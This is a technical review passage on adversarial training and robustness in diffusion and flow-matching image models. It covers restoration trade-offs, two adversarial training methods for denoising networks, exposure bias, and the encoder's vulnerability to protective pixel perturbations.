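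The seed has to change from one input to the next. If a developer fixes it to make results repeatable, the model is deterministic again and the theorem applies. In the one-number case, the output is then Y/2 plus a constant, which has a variance of only 0.5 across inputs.

Randomness also can't help when the correct answer changes sharply. Suppose X is either 1 or −1 with equal probability, and adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives Y. The chance that X is 1 is about 12% at Y = −0.25 and about 88% at Y = 0.25. A model that samples correctly must change its output probabilities just as quickly between these two inputs. The argument for random models therefore relies on the assumption, stated in the 2022 paper, that small input changes have little effect on the range of plausible originals.

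Some theory supports the assumption. Altekrüger, Hagemann and Steidl (2023) note in *Conditional Generative Models are Provably Robust* that this range is known in classical statistics to be quite stable under small changes to the observation, and they prove a matching result for suitably trained generators. *Outlier-robust Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) shows that one diffusion method for restoration is stable in this sense, but that this stability does not protect against outliers (measurements that are badly wrong).

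### Stability bounds for flow models

Hotegni, Sonntag and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz-Controlled Flow Matching for Robust Image Restoration*, proved bounds from the other side, which limit how sensitive a random model can be. They studied flow-matching models, whose networks predict a direction at each step. Some models start from the damaged picture plus noise. Others start from pure noise and receive the damaged picture as guidance throughout. If the predicted direction has Lipschitz constant ρ with respect to the current state and ρ_c with respect to the guidance, then with the same noise the output changes by at most the following multiple of the input change:

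$$e^{\rho} \;\;\text{(start from the damaged picture)}, \qquad \frac{\rho_c}{\rho}\big(e^{\rho}-1\big) \;\;\text{(guidance)}$$

With ρ = 3, the multiple is about 20 when starting from the damaged picture. With guidance it is still about 3.2, even with a ρ_c of only 0.5, because the flow amplifies any small difference the guidance introduces. These are worst cases, and a particular model may do far better.

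They then attacked several face-restoration models and trained two flow models to be less sensitive. Their method limited how much the network's layers could amplify a change and included an inner search for disturbances that altered the predicted direction too much. The table gives the average ratio of output change to input change under attack, and the FID without an attack.

| Model | Average ratio | FID |
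|---|---|---|
| GFPGAN (deterministic) | 3.01 | 46.16 |
| ELIR (flow from a first estimate plus noise) | 12.82 | 39.94 |
| Flow from the damaged picture plus noise | 0.52 | 37.05 |
| The same, with sensitivity control | 0.47 | 40.77 |
| Flow from pure noise, with guidance | 0.23 | 40.24 |
| The same, with sensitivity control | 0.26 | 57.04 |

Two ordinary flow models beat GFPGAN on both measures, which fits the claim that stochastic models can avoid the trade-off. ELIR also adds noise but was the most sensitive model in the comparison, so adding noise does not guarantee stability.

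Controlling sensitivity still made FID worse in both cases, and in the guided model it reduced the largest ratio (from 0.95 to 0.56) but not the average. The theorem doesn't imply that FID must get worse. A more likely cause is that a restricted network is worse at restoring fine detail. The attack was fairly weak, with 20 rounds and no access to gradients, so the real ratios may be higher.

### How the classifier trade-off differs

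The trade-off in classifiers has a different cause from the one in restoration. In Zhang and colleagues' striped example, inputs with different correct labels lie within the perturbation budget of each other. If gaps wider than twice the budget separated the classes, one classifier could label everything correctly and resist every attack within the budget. In restoration, shrinking the budget doesn't remove the conflict, because a single damaged picture already has several good answers. The closer a deterministic restoration model comes to the true distribution, the smaller the change an attacker needs to make to the input.

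A stable classifier can lose accuracy, whereas the stable estimate Y/2 has the lowest average error of any estimate but loses variety and detail. This difference follows from the objectives, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares. A robust classifier minimises the worst loss near each example, while a generator minimises the distance between two distributions. A restoration model trained for stability can therefore have low pixel error while its FID gets worse.

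Restoration models also face a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Ohayon and colleagues (2024) explain that a model that accurately recovers two different originals from nearly identical damaged copies must be unstable, much as a classifier is at the border between two stripes. They argue that better training can reduce the classifier's instability, but that nothing can do so for a deterministic restoration model, because the damage has destroyed the information it would need.

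Choosing labels at random doesn't help with the stripes either. An attacker can move an input from each of two neighbouring stripes to the same point between them. Any label the classifier gives that point, random or not, is wrong for one of the two inputs, so its average error under attack is at least 50%.

### Generation from noise alone

A model that generates pictures without a prompt or source image has no damaged input to match, so the restoration theorem doesn't apply. It only has to turn random noise into realistic pictures, and different noise vectors should give different pictures. But a related limit applies when the pictures fall into well-separated groups.

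Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, studied generators that turn noise into an output in one pass, such as GANs. Suppose the data form two equally common bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1 and with centres a distance d apart. A generator g that reproduces them exactly must satisfy

$$\mathrm{Lip}(g) \ge e^{d^2/8}$$

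The lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is about 7 for d = 4 and about 3,000 for d = 8. With d = 20, one type of one-pass generator filled the gap between the groups with false samples, and a GAN left out parts of the data. A diffusion model reproduced both groups even though its network had a fairly small Lipschitz constant. Salmona and colleagues suggest that the whole sampling chain is much more sensitive than the network because it runs the network many times. Nobody knows whether real photographs form groups as separate as these.

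When the data have no such gaps, the map from noise to data can be stable. *Lipschitz regularity in Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (Stéphanovitch, 2026) proves that an ideal flow has a finite Lipschitz constant for a broad class of distributions, roughly those with thin tails, no holes and no very rapid fluctuations. *Distribution estimation via Flow Matching with Lipschitz guarantees* (2025) identifies other distributions for which no such bound on the flow is possible.

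The restoration theorem does not explain why adversarial training harmed the CIFAR-10 model of Briglia and colleagues. A single denoising step is deterministic and has a noisy input, as in the theorem, but its output doesn't have to look real. The loss trains the network to predict an average, as with Y/2. The variety comes from the sampler's random starting point and, in many samplers, from fresh noise at each step.

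Training can still reduce quality if it makes the prediction smoother than the correct average. When X is either 1 or −1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the correct average has a slope of 4 at Y = 0, and about 6% of inputs fall within 0.25 of that point. A network limited to a gentler slope there makes predictions too close to zero, between the two real values. In a picture, that would be a blend of two sharp images.

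## Adversarial training of the denoising network

Two teams have trained the denoising network against one-step adversarial perturbations. Image quality, measured by FID, worsened for Briglia and colleagues and improved for Wang and colleagues, who fine-tuned a generator of small ImageNet images. Both teams started by correcting the adversarial training method used for classifiers.

### Why the target has to move

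In a simple example, the image is a single number, x₀ = 1, at a step where ᾱ = 0.64. The mixing equation multiplies the image by 0.8 and the noise by 0.6, so with noise of 0.5 the network receives 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. If an adversary raises the noise by δ = 0.2, the network receives 1.22 instead.

A robust classifier gives the same answer before and after a disturbance, but a denoising network has to change its noise prediction to recover the same clean image. Suppose a noisy pixel is 0.8 times its clean value plus 0.6 times the noise. With a clean value of 1 and noise of 0.5, the noisy pixel is 1.1. A disturbance that raises the noise by 0.2 raises the pixel to 1.22. If the network still predicts 0.5, the implied clean value is (1.22 − 0.6 × 0.5)/0.8 = 1.15, which is wrong. If it predicts 0.7, the implied value is (1.22 − 0.6 × 0.7)/0.8 = 1, which is correct. The training target therefore has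 to rise by the same 0.2 as the noise.

A classifier needs to be invariant, meaning that f(x + δ) = f(x), while the denoising network needs to be equivariant, meaning that its output shifts with its input. *What is Adversarial Training for Diffusion Models?* (Briglia, Mirza and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, presents this as the fundamental difference between adversarial training for classifiers and for diffusion models.

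They tried invariance anyway. A loss modelled on TRADES would be

$$\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon\big\|^2+\lambda_t\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t',t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big\|^2,\qquad x_t'=x_t+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\delta$$

On CIFAR-10 this gave an FID of 356.9, against 7.2 for ordinary training. The invariant model also failed on toy data. When the training points lay on a plane in three dimensions, its samples missed the plane altogether. In another test, Briglia and colleagues built butterfly pictures from 25 fixed patterns so they could measure exactly how far a generated picture was from the data. With invariance, the model recovered the data only as they reduced the penalty's weight.

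The repaired loss moves the target by δ:

$$\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon\big\|^2+\lambda_t\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t',t)-\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+\delta\big]\big\|^2$$

A little algebra shows what the new penalty does. Write x̂₀(x) for the clean image that the network's prediction implies at state x. Substituting the mixing equation gives

$$\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t',t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\delta\big\|^2=\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\big\|\hat x_0(x_t')-\hat x_0(x_t)\big\|^2$$

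Equivariance of the predicted noise is therefore the same as invariance of the implied clean image. This is sensible for small disturbances, but many clean images could have produced the same noisy state, and the correct average of them changes from state to state. The penalty is zero only if the implied image doesn't change at all nearby, so a heavy penalty reduces differences that the network should keep.

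### The loss, the budget and the search

Briglia and colleagues choose how far the adversary may go according to the step. In their standard setting, the largest change to any number in the state is

$$\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;r_t=(1-\bar\alpha_t)+\tfrac{8}{255}\,\beta$$

where r_t is the limit on δ and β is a random number between 0.5 and 2. With β = 1, the limit is about 1.02 near the noisy end (ᾱ = 0.01), 0.39 at ᾱ = 0.64 and 0.04 when the image is almost clean (ᾱ = 0.99). Pixel values in these models run from −1 to 1, so the early budgets are enormous by the standards of classifier training. They shrink because a large disturbance in the middle of the process, when the content of the picture is taking shape, can merge the paths to different images and smooth the results too much. The β term keeps the penalty from vanishing at the last steps.

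Each training update then goes as follows:

1. Draw an image, a step and some noise, and mix them into x_t.
2. Draw a random δ within the budget.
3. Take one gradient step of size r_t/√3 that makes the network's prediction move as far as possible from its prediction at x_t, and clip δ back to the budget.
4. Update the weights on the two-part loss.

The factor √3 appears because numbers drawn uniformly between −r and r have a standard deviation of r/√3. The weight λ_t is larger where the disturbance is smaller, and a global constant of 0.3 sets its overall strength.

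The search in step 3 seems slightly mismatched with the loss, because it maximises the change in the prediction, while the loss is lowest when that change is exactly δ. The search therefore doesn't directly look for the inputs with the highest penalty, although the two goals probably overlap a good deal in practice.

An ordinary update takes one forward and one backward pass. The search adds another backward pass, and the second term doubles the original two. Briglia and colleagues report that training takes about 2.5 times as long as a result, while generating pictures takes no longer than before. They also tried using the random δ without the search, which takes less computation but is much less effective.

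### Clean and corrupted training data

The method's main claimed advantage is that it tolerates bad training data. Briglia and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2 to 90% of the training images, then compared the generated images with the clean originals. The arrows in the table point from the results of ordinary training to those of adversarial training.

| FID | Clean training images | 90% noisy, strength 0.1 | 90% noisy, strength 0.2 |
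|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.2 → 28.68 | 58.05 → 24.70 | 102.68 → 24.81 |
| CelebA (faces) | 3.49 → 19.83 | 54.90 → 14.54 | 96.03 → 16.53 |
| LSUN Bedroom | 9.90 → 57.13 | 53.81 → 44.07 | 95.85 → 44.27 |

When trained on noisy data, the ordinary model learned to reproduce the noise, while the adversarially trained one mostly didn't. The gains were smaller on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, where scores fell from 97.6 to 83.8 and from 129.4 to 80.3.

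Adversarial training on clean data made FID four times as large on CIFAR-10 and nearly six times as large on faces and bedrooms, so Briglia and colleagues' description of the CIFAR-10 result as "a slight increase" is hard to accept. They suggest that FID penalises the model for removing the background noise typical of CIFAR-10 photographs, and the objects remain recognisable. But their bedroom images have fewer intricate details, and they acknowledge that the generated images vary less. Longer training restored some of the detail.

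Searching for the disturbances, rather than choosing them at random, matters a lot. With random disturbances, FID on the noisy CIFAR-10 sets was 79.21 and 68.04. At the lower noise strength this is worse than ordinary training (58.05), though Briglia and colleagues describe the random version as far better than the baselines.

They also compared their method with a noise-aware one by Daras and colleagues, which uses information about which training images are noisy and how strong the noise is. When that information was unreliable or missing, the noise-aware method scored between 94.5 and 109.7, against about 25 for adversarial training. One of these tests was harsh because it labelled images correctly as clean or noisy only 10% of the time. On clean data the noise-aware method did better, at 14.0 and 14.9.

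Adversarial training also seems to reduce copying of training images. Briglia and colleagues generated 50,000 images from each CIFAR-10 model and compared them with the training set using DINOv2, a network that turns pictures into feature vectors. A similarity above 0.9 roughly means the same picture. The adversarially trained model produced fewer such near-copies, and its similarities were lower overall. Smoothing could explain some of the drop, because a softened copy of a training photograph probably scores lower than a sharp one, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from a real reduction in copying.

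### Results under attack

To test robustness, Briglia and colleagues attacked the sampler. At each attacked step, an adversary with full access to the network shifts the state to disrupt the path to the final image. They present this as a tool for studying sensitivity, since real users could rarely interfere with a generator at that level. The table gives FID on CIFAR-10 for a one-step attack, a 20-step attack, and a 20-step attack that also averages its gradients over five random draws.

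| Steps attacked (of 1,000) | Ordinary model, one-step attack | Robust model, one-step | Robust model, 20-step | Robust model, 20-step with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 | 28.68 | 28.68 | 28.68 |
| 250 | 49.8 | 19.29 | 22.7 | 25.9 |
| 500 | 131.7 | 52.0 | 55.8 | 61.2 |
| 750 | 190.4 | 90.7 | 98.1 | 100.2 |
| 1,000 | 243.4 | 127.7 | 128.6 | 132.6 |

Classifiers trained with a one-step search sometimes resist only one-step attacks. The robust model did not show this failure, since stronger attacks raised its FID by only a few points. But at 750 steps and beyond, neither model produced usable images.

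All three attacks improved the robust model's FID at 250 steps, and Briglia and colleagues don't explain why. The disturbance may put back some of the grain that the model smoothed away. Each attacked step moves every number by the standard deviation of the fresh noise that the sampler adds at that step, so the attack is like adding a lot of extra noise. Two other results also fit this explanation. On all three datasets in the earlier table, the robust models scored better after training on noisy images than on clean ones. And on clean CIFAR-10, the robust model did better with 500 sampling steps (24.34) than with 1,000 (28.68), perhaps because fewer steps meant less smoothing.

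Colour could also contribute. Pictures made with 500 steps had more detail and brighter, more saturated colours, and Briglia and colleagues thought them closer to real CIFAR-10 images. A direct test would measure the amount of fine texture in the pictures with and without the attack, as Lin and colleagues did for pixel diffusion models.

### Errors that build up while sampling

Wang and colleagues instead wanted better images from a model that is not under attack, and they treated the sampler's own errors as the perturbation. The mismatch these errors create between training and sampling is usually called exposure bias.

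They measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Let q be the true distribution of states and p_θ the sampler's. If the starting noise is off by at most γ₀ and each of T steps adds an error of at most γ/T, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(x_t)\,\|\,p_\theta(x_t)\big)\;\le\;\gamma_0+\frac{T-t}{T}\,\gamma$$

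The bound grows with each sampling step, reaching 1 after 50 steps that each add 0.02. The step errors are small only if the states follow a bell curve or each step changes the state very little. Real images don't follow a bell curve, and samplers that use only a few steps take large ones.

Their remedy comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model on the worst distribution within some distance of the true one. Suppose that, at every sampling step, the network's loss is at most η₀ for every input distribution within a divergence η₀ of the true one. The starting noise lies within that range, so the output of the first step does too. That output is the input to the next step, so the same holds for every later step, and the final error is at most η₀ instead of a sum of errors over the steps. The guarantee depends on training reaching such a low loss at every step, which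 nobody can check for a real network.

No one can search over distributions either. Wang and colleagues prove that the worst distribution corresponds to adding some disturbance Δ to each training state, and that Δ is probably small. They don't know which disturbance it is, so they train against the worst one of limited length, using the one-step search described earlier with this as the correct prediction:

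$$\epsilon^{*}=\epsilon+\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Training against the worst disturbance is a reasonable substitution but not a proof, so the case for the method rests on the experiments.

### The "free" variant and its results

A full three-step search needs three passes to find Δ and a fourth to update the weights. Wang and colleagues instead use "free" adversarial training, a shortcut in which each backward pass gives the gradients for both the weights and Δ. They update both, and repeat this three or five times on the same image, timestep and noise. Training takes about as long as ordinary training with the same number of updates, and quality was similar or better. With four samplers on CIFAR-10, the FID was 3.97, 3.42, 5.98 and 6.05 with the shortcut, and 4.02, 3.37, 6.42 and 7.60 with the full search.

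They fine-tuned an already trained model called ADM and compared the result with the original model, ADM after the same amount of extra ordinary training, and a 2023 method by Ning and colleagues that adds random noise to the training states. The table shows selected FID scores, including cases where another method scored better.

| Data and sampler | Steps | Original | Extra ordinary training | Random noise | Adversarial |
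|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IDDPM (random) | 5 | 37.99 | 36.91 | 47.57 | 37.15 |
| CIFAR-10, IDDPM (random) | 50 | 4.55 | 4.34 | 3.42 | 3.34 |
| CIFAR-10, DDIM (deterministic) | 50 | 4.68 | 4.15 | 4.89 | 3.07 |
| ImageNet, DPM-Solver (deterministic) | 5 | 27.72 | 27.82 | 32.43 | 17.36 |
| ImageNet, DPM-Solver (deterministic) | 50 | 4.24 | 4.15 | 9.68 | 4.34 |
| ImageNet, IDDPM (random) | 50 | 5.30 | 5.26 | 3.83 | 4.01 |

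Across four samplers and both datasets, adversarial training gave the best score in 37 of 40 comparisons with 5 to 50 sampling steps. With 100 or 200 steps, it gave the best score in 12 of 16, usually by small margins.

The random-noise method serves as a control because its target doesn't move. The network sees extra noise but learns to predict only the original noise. If the extra noise is a tenth as strong as the original, the best prediction is about 1% too small. A slightly small prediction can help, and one of the samplers that Wang and colleagues tested scales predictions down on purpose. With the deterministic DDIM sampler on CIFAR-10, the random-noise method did better than extra ordinary training at 20 steps (4.58 against 6.80) but much worse at 200 (8.44 against 4.22). Adversarial training, whose target moves, scored 3.23 at 200 steps. So a fixed target isn't always very harmful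 when the disturbance is tiny, but it becomes a problem once other errors are small.

Adversarial training also improved a measure other than FID. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier only on generated CIFAR-10 images and tested it on real ones. It reached 91.6% accuracy with images from the adversarially trained model and 91.0% with images from the original, compared with 92.5% after training on real photographs. However, the generated images may have become slightly less varied. With the two deterministic samplers on ImageNet and at least 8 steps, precision, which measures realism, rose by 0.02 to 0.04, while recall, which measures variety, stayed level or fell by up to 0.02.

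The largest test used a consistency model, which maps a noisy state directly to a finished image. Wang and colleagues built one from Stable Diffusion v1.5 at 512 by 512 pixels and trained it on about 650,000 captioned images. Adversarial training lowered FID from 25.43 to 23.34 with one sampling step and from 12.62 to 10.68 with eight, and the generated images matched their prompts slightly better. Invariance is the right property for this network because it outputs the clean image, which should stay the same when the noisy state is disturbed.

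### Why the results point in opposite directions

Both methods shift the network's target by the same amount. Disturbing the state by Δ is equivalent to disturbing the noise by δ = Δ/√(1−ᾱ_t), so Wang and colleagues' target, ε + Δ/√(1−ᾱ_t), equals ε + δ. Briglia and colleagues replace ε, the true noise, with the network's own prediction. They add their penalty to the ordinary loss, while Wang and colleagues train only on disturbed states.

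That difference matters less than it might seem. Suppose the image is one number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, with ᾱ = 0.64 as before. The best estimate of the image is then 0.8 times the state. If training adds random disturbances with a mean square of v, the best multiple becomes

$$\frac{0.8}{1+v}\;\;\text{(Wang and colleagues)},\qquad \frac{0.8}{1+\lambda_t v}\;\;\text{(Briglia and colleagues)}$$

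Both losses pull the estimate towards the average image, and the strength of the pull depends largely on the size of the disturbance. Disturbances spread evenly within Briglia and colleagues' budget of 0.39 give v ≈ 0.05, which lowers the multiple to about 0.76 when the penalty weight is 1. Wang and colleagues' disturbances on CIFAR-10 give v below 0.0001, and the multiple stays at 0.80. These figures are rough, because real adversarial disturbances are chosen in the worst directions and real images don't follow a bell curve, but the gap between the two methods is very wide.

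The table sets out the main differences in the experiments. The lengths are Euclidean, over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image.

| Difference | Wang and colleagues | Briglia and colleagues | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest disturbance on CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | About 1 to 59, depending on the step | Partly, for small sizes |
| Starting point | Mostly fine-tuning | Mostly from scratch | Yes, by Wang and colleagues |
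| Weight of the stability term | Built into the loss | 0.3, beside the ordinary loss | Only by eye |
| Sampling steps | 5 to 200 | 300 to 1,000 | Partly |
| Shape of the limit | Total length | Each number separately | Yes, by Wang and colleagues |

Budget size is the strongest candidate. Wang and colleagues varied the length of each search step on CIFAR-10. With the IDDPM sampler and 5 sampling steps, the original model had an FID of 37.99. A search-step length of 0.1 gave 37.15, but 0.5 gave a much worse 63.73. At 50 sampling steps, a length of 0.5 still helped (3.42 against 4.55). A length of 0.05 also did badly at 5 sampling steps, with 51.72, which is puzzling because a tiny disturbance ought to behave like ordinary fine-tuning. The best size is evidently hard to predict. Their largest disturbance was at most 2.5 long, while Briglia and colleagues allow about 22 at ᾱ = 0.64. Neither team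 ran its method at the other's scale.

Fine-tuning alone can't explain the difference. Wang and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 models from scratch, and the adversarial version lagged behind ordinary training for the first 100,000 updates but was clearly ahead by 200,000. Briglia and colleagues fine-tuned face models, using their loss only for the last 100 epochs. The FID scores were 23.3 and 25.8, worse than the 14.54 and 16.53 from full adversarial training but far better than ordinary training. They tested only noisy training data, so it is unknown whether fine-tuning would also protect quality on clean data.

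A heavier penalty smooths the output more. Briglia and colleagues compared weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on bedroom pictures, and the heavier weights left less noise and less detail. A weight of 0.5 smoothed too much on every dataset they tried. They don't report clean-data FID for the different weights, so we can't tell how much of the quality loss a lighter penalty would avoid.

The number of sampling steps explains part of the conflict. On clean CIFAR-10, the ordinary model of Briglia and colleagues scored 7.2 with 1,000 steps, 28.07 with 500 and 224.38 with 300. The robust model scored 28.68, 24.34 and 37.89 at the same step counts, so it did better in both shorter runs. Wang and colleagues also found that adversarial training helps most when there are few steps. But the ordinary model's collapse probably has more to do with how the steps were skipped than with how few there were, since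 Wang and colleagues' ordinary model reached 4.55 with 50. At 500 steps, the ordinary model also still had the better Inception Score (8.46 against 7.53), which measures how recognisable and varied the pictures are.

The shape of the limit on the perturbation is the easiest explanation to dismiss. When Wang and colleagues limited each number in the perturbation separately, as Briglia and colleagues do, the 50-step FID was 3.87 with IDDPM and 3.63 with DDIM. Those scores are worse than the ones they got by limiting the perturbation's total length (3.34 and 3.07), but better than the original model's.

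A small budget therefore looks like the main reason that Wang and colleagues' pictures improved, though a direct comparison would be needed to confirm this. The comparison would also have to include attacks because, as Briglia and colleagues point out, Wang and colleagues never measured how their models behave when an adversary disturbs the sampler. A network trained on disturbances 40 times shorter may have gained little protection.

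### Training on the sampler's own mistakes

Later work on exposure bias has mostly tried to reproduce the sampler's real errors during training rather than search for the worst one. The direct way is to run the sampler and train on the states it produces. *MixFlow Training* (2025) notes that this suits generators with few steps, such as some video models, but needs too much computation for models with many.

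*ReflexFlow* (2025) uses the idea in flow matching. It occasionally feeds the network its own drifted states during training and adjusts the target to steer them back, so the target again changes with the error. It also gives more weight to the broad shapes and colours that the network tends to miss in the early steps. On 64-by-64 face pictures, this cut FID by about 36%. *Exposure Bias Can Alleviate Itself via Directional and Frequency Rectification* (2026) combines the same two components in a framework called DEFAR. *SOAR* (2026) applies a similar correction during fine-tuning, after the main training. It lets the model drift off the correct path and explicitly trains it to return.

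These methods take less computation to get the quality gains that Wang and colleagues wanted, because a sampler's typical errors are easier to collect than its worst ones. They are less obviously useful for robustness, because an attacker can choose a disturbance that the sampler would almost never produce by itself, and training on typical errors does not expose the network to such disturbances.

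## Adversarial training of the encoder that compresses images or sound

When a user asks a latent diffusion model to edit a photograph, the denoising network receives the photograph only as a code made by the image encoder. If a faint change to the pixels changes that code a lot, the denoising network starts from the wrong code and the decoder produces the wrong picture, even if both work well. Training the denoising network on small disturbances of its own input helps little, because a small change to the pixels can cause a large change to the code. The encoder also affects images generated from a prompt alone, because it determined what kind of codes the denoising network learned to produce.

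### How far a code can move

Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, studied three tools that perturb pictures to stop diffusion models from copying or editing them. In tests on anime, paintings, landscapes and portraits, the largest change in the encoder's code could be ten times as large as the largest change in the pixels, measured on a common scale.

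The factor of ten matters because a diffusion editor adds noise to the picture before editing it. Halfway through the schedule (ᾱ = 0.5), picture and noise have equal weight. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, a change of 8/255 of the brightness range is 0.063, or about 6% of the noise's standard deviation, so the noise mostly masks it. A change ten times as large is about 63%, which is much harder to mask.

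Two further tests also suggested that the encoder was the vulnerable part. When Xue and colleagues decoded the attacked codes without any denoising, the pictures already showed the blur and coloured patterns of the spoiled edits. When they attacked the code directly, with nearly ten times the budget used on pixels, the denoising network still predicted the noise reasonably well. Yang and colleagues later fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on directly attacked codes and found that an attack was much less effective when it could not use the encoder's gradients.

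If the encoder is the weak point, a diffusion model without one should be hard to attack. Xue and Chen (2024) tested this in *Pixel is a Barrier* on models that denoise pixels directly. For each model, they searched for perturbations that raised its denoising loss, then edited the perturbed pictures by adding noise and removing it. The table gives the FID of the edited pictures.

| Model | No attack | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
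|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 (latent) | 45 | 113 | 179 | 226 |
| DiT (latent) | 131 | 167 | 186 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion (pixels) | 109 | 109 | 110 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, first stage (pixels) | 186 | 187 | 188 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF, second stage (pixels) | 85 | 87 | 82 | 86 |

An attack that back-propagated through the whole editing process also failed on the pixel models. The last row is weaker evidence because the second stage of DeepFloyd IF takes a small copy of the picture as guidance, and Xue and Chen did not attack that copy. But the other two pixel models had no such copy.

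### Encoder or denoising network

An earlier study, *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023), had placed the weakness in the denoising network. It attacked one component of Stable Diffusion v1.5 at a time, altering the picture to move that component's internal output as far as possible from its output on the clean picture. It then scored the edited pictures with CLIP, an automatic measure of how well a picture fits the prompt. Clean pictures scored 34.74 and pictures with random noise 34.18. Attacking the encoder gave 33.82, barely worse than random noise, while attacking one kind of layer in the denoising network gave 29.89. For inpainting, in which the model redraws only part of a picture, attacking the encoder lowered the score more (to 33.04, against 33.44 for the same layers and 34.4 without an attack).

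Part of the disagreement is over what it means to attack a component. The 2023 study perturbed only pixels, so every perturbation reached the denoising network through the encoder, and the search could exploit the encoder's amplification. The best component for a search to target is therefore not necessarily the one that fails. Perturbing the code the encoder produces tests the denoising network without the encoder, and the network held up in that test.

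Later work mostly supports the encoder explanation. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CAT*, tried to undo nine protective perturbations by retraining parts of the autoencoder, the encoder and decoder together. They added small trainable layers, called adapters, to the encoder, the decoder or both, and trained them for 1,000 steps to rebuild the protected pictures accurately:

$$\min_{E,\,D}\;\big\|D\big(E(x_a)\big)-x_a\big\|^2$$

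Here x_a is a protected picture, E the encoder and D the decoder. Training needs no inner search for perturbations, since the protection tools have already made them. Peng and colleagues then used the protected photographs to train Stable Diffusion v2.1 to generate a person's face. They scored the generated faces for similarity to the person and for image quality. The table shows their results on celebrity portraits, averaged over the nine protections.

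| Adapters on | Similarity | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Decoder only | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Encoder only | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54 |

Retraining only the decoder barely improved similarity, as Peng and colleagues had predicted, although it improved quality somewhat. They also found that a diffusion model could learn the distorted codes about as well as clean ones, and that the protections worked because the codes represented the wrong picture.

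However, the denoising network can also be attacked. In *Pixel Is Not a Barrier*, Shih, Peng and colleagues (2025) successfully attacked pixel-space models by disturbing the denoising network's internal features instead of raising its loss. The 2023 study also targeted internal features, so it may have found a real weakness that attacks on the loss miss. Hardening the encoder would block the easiest attack but would not protect the denoising network from this one.

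### Training the encoder against its worst reconstructions

*Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) introduced SRL-VAE, an adversarially trained version of an existing encoder. An autoencoder should return the picture it receives, so its inner search needs no judge. The search looks for the small change δ that makes the reconstruction worst, and each step runs only the encoder and decoder, with no chain of sampling steps. In outline, the objective is

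$$\min_{E}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 8/255} L_{\text{rec}}(x+\delta)\Big]+\lambda\,L_{\text{tie}}(E,E_0)$$

L_rec(x + δ) is the reconstruction error on the altered picture, and L_tie measures how far the new encoder's codes are from those of the original encoder E₀. The weight λ balances the two. Training updates only the encoder, not the decoder.

Training used 100,000 images and 5,000 steps, far less than training a generator takes. Reconstruction FID (rFID) compares a set of images with the same images after they pass through the encoder and decoder. It improved from 8.79 to 7.92 on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and from 3.71 to 3.09 on ImageNet. LPIPS, the perceptual distance between each image and its reconstruction, got slightly worse. The reconstructions looked more like real photographs as a group but were individually slightly further from their originals,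 and closeness to the original may matter more to someone editing a family portrait.

The effect on generation is still unclear. A generator trained on the new codes reached an FID of 91.27, against 91.54 with the original encoder, but it trained for only ten epochs. An FID above 90 means the generator has barely started to learn, so the 0.27 gap is almost no evidence of how finished generators would compare.

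The robustness tests used three tools for protecting pictures: PhotoGuard (in the version that attacks the encoder), Mist and Glaze. The new encoder withstood all three, but the Glaze test was less demanding. Glaze is closed software with an unknown method, so the testers could not adapt it to the new encoder. That result therefore shows that perturbations made for other encoders fail on the new one. An attacker with the new encoder's weights could search directly for perturbations that work against it.

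### What the tie to the original code preserves

Without the tie to the original codes, the reconstruction error would still stop the encoder from giving every picture the same code, but the encoder could produce codes unlike any the denoising network was trained on. The denoising network and the decoder both learned from the original codes, so keeping the new codes close to them lets a developer put the new encoder into an existing generator without retraining anything else.

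A toy case shows how an encoder can become more stable without changing its codes for real pictures. Let a picture consist of two numbers, u and v. In real photographs u varies from 0 to 1 and v is always 0. The original encoder computes

$$E_0(u,v)=u+10v$$

and the decoder reads the code as u. An attacker who sets v to 0.03 shifts the code by 0.3, nearly a third of its range. The encoder E(u, v) = u gives every real photograph exactly the same code as before and ignores v, so that attack fails. Quality doesn't change, because the decoder and the denoising network receive just what they did before.

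In the same example, an attacker can still change the code by moving u by 0.03, because real photographs differ in u and the code must record those differences. The encoder can learn to ignore only changes that never occur in real pictures. In real photographs, unlike the toy ones, v may sometimes carry a little texture. An encoder that ignores v loses that texture, which may be one reason for the slightly worse LPIPS.

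The tie also keeps the faults of the original code. Yue, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RoAR-VAE*, trained an autoencoder whose codes did not have to match an older one. They mixed random noise into each code and trained helper networks to recover two things from the result: the original picture, and the features that DINOv2 computes from it. The errors of the helper networks then trained the encoder. Yue and colleagues explain the benefit through the signal-to-noise ratio. If the codes vary with variance ν along some direction, and t is the share of noise in the mixture, the ratio along that direction is

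$$\mathrm{SNR}(t)=\frac{(1-t)^2\,\nu}{t^2}$$

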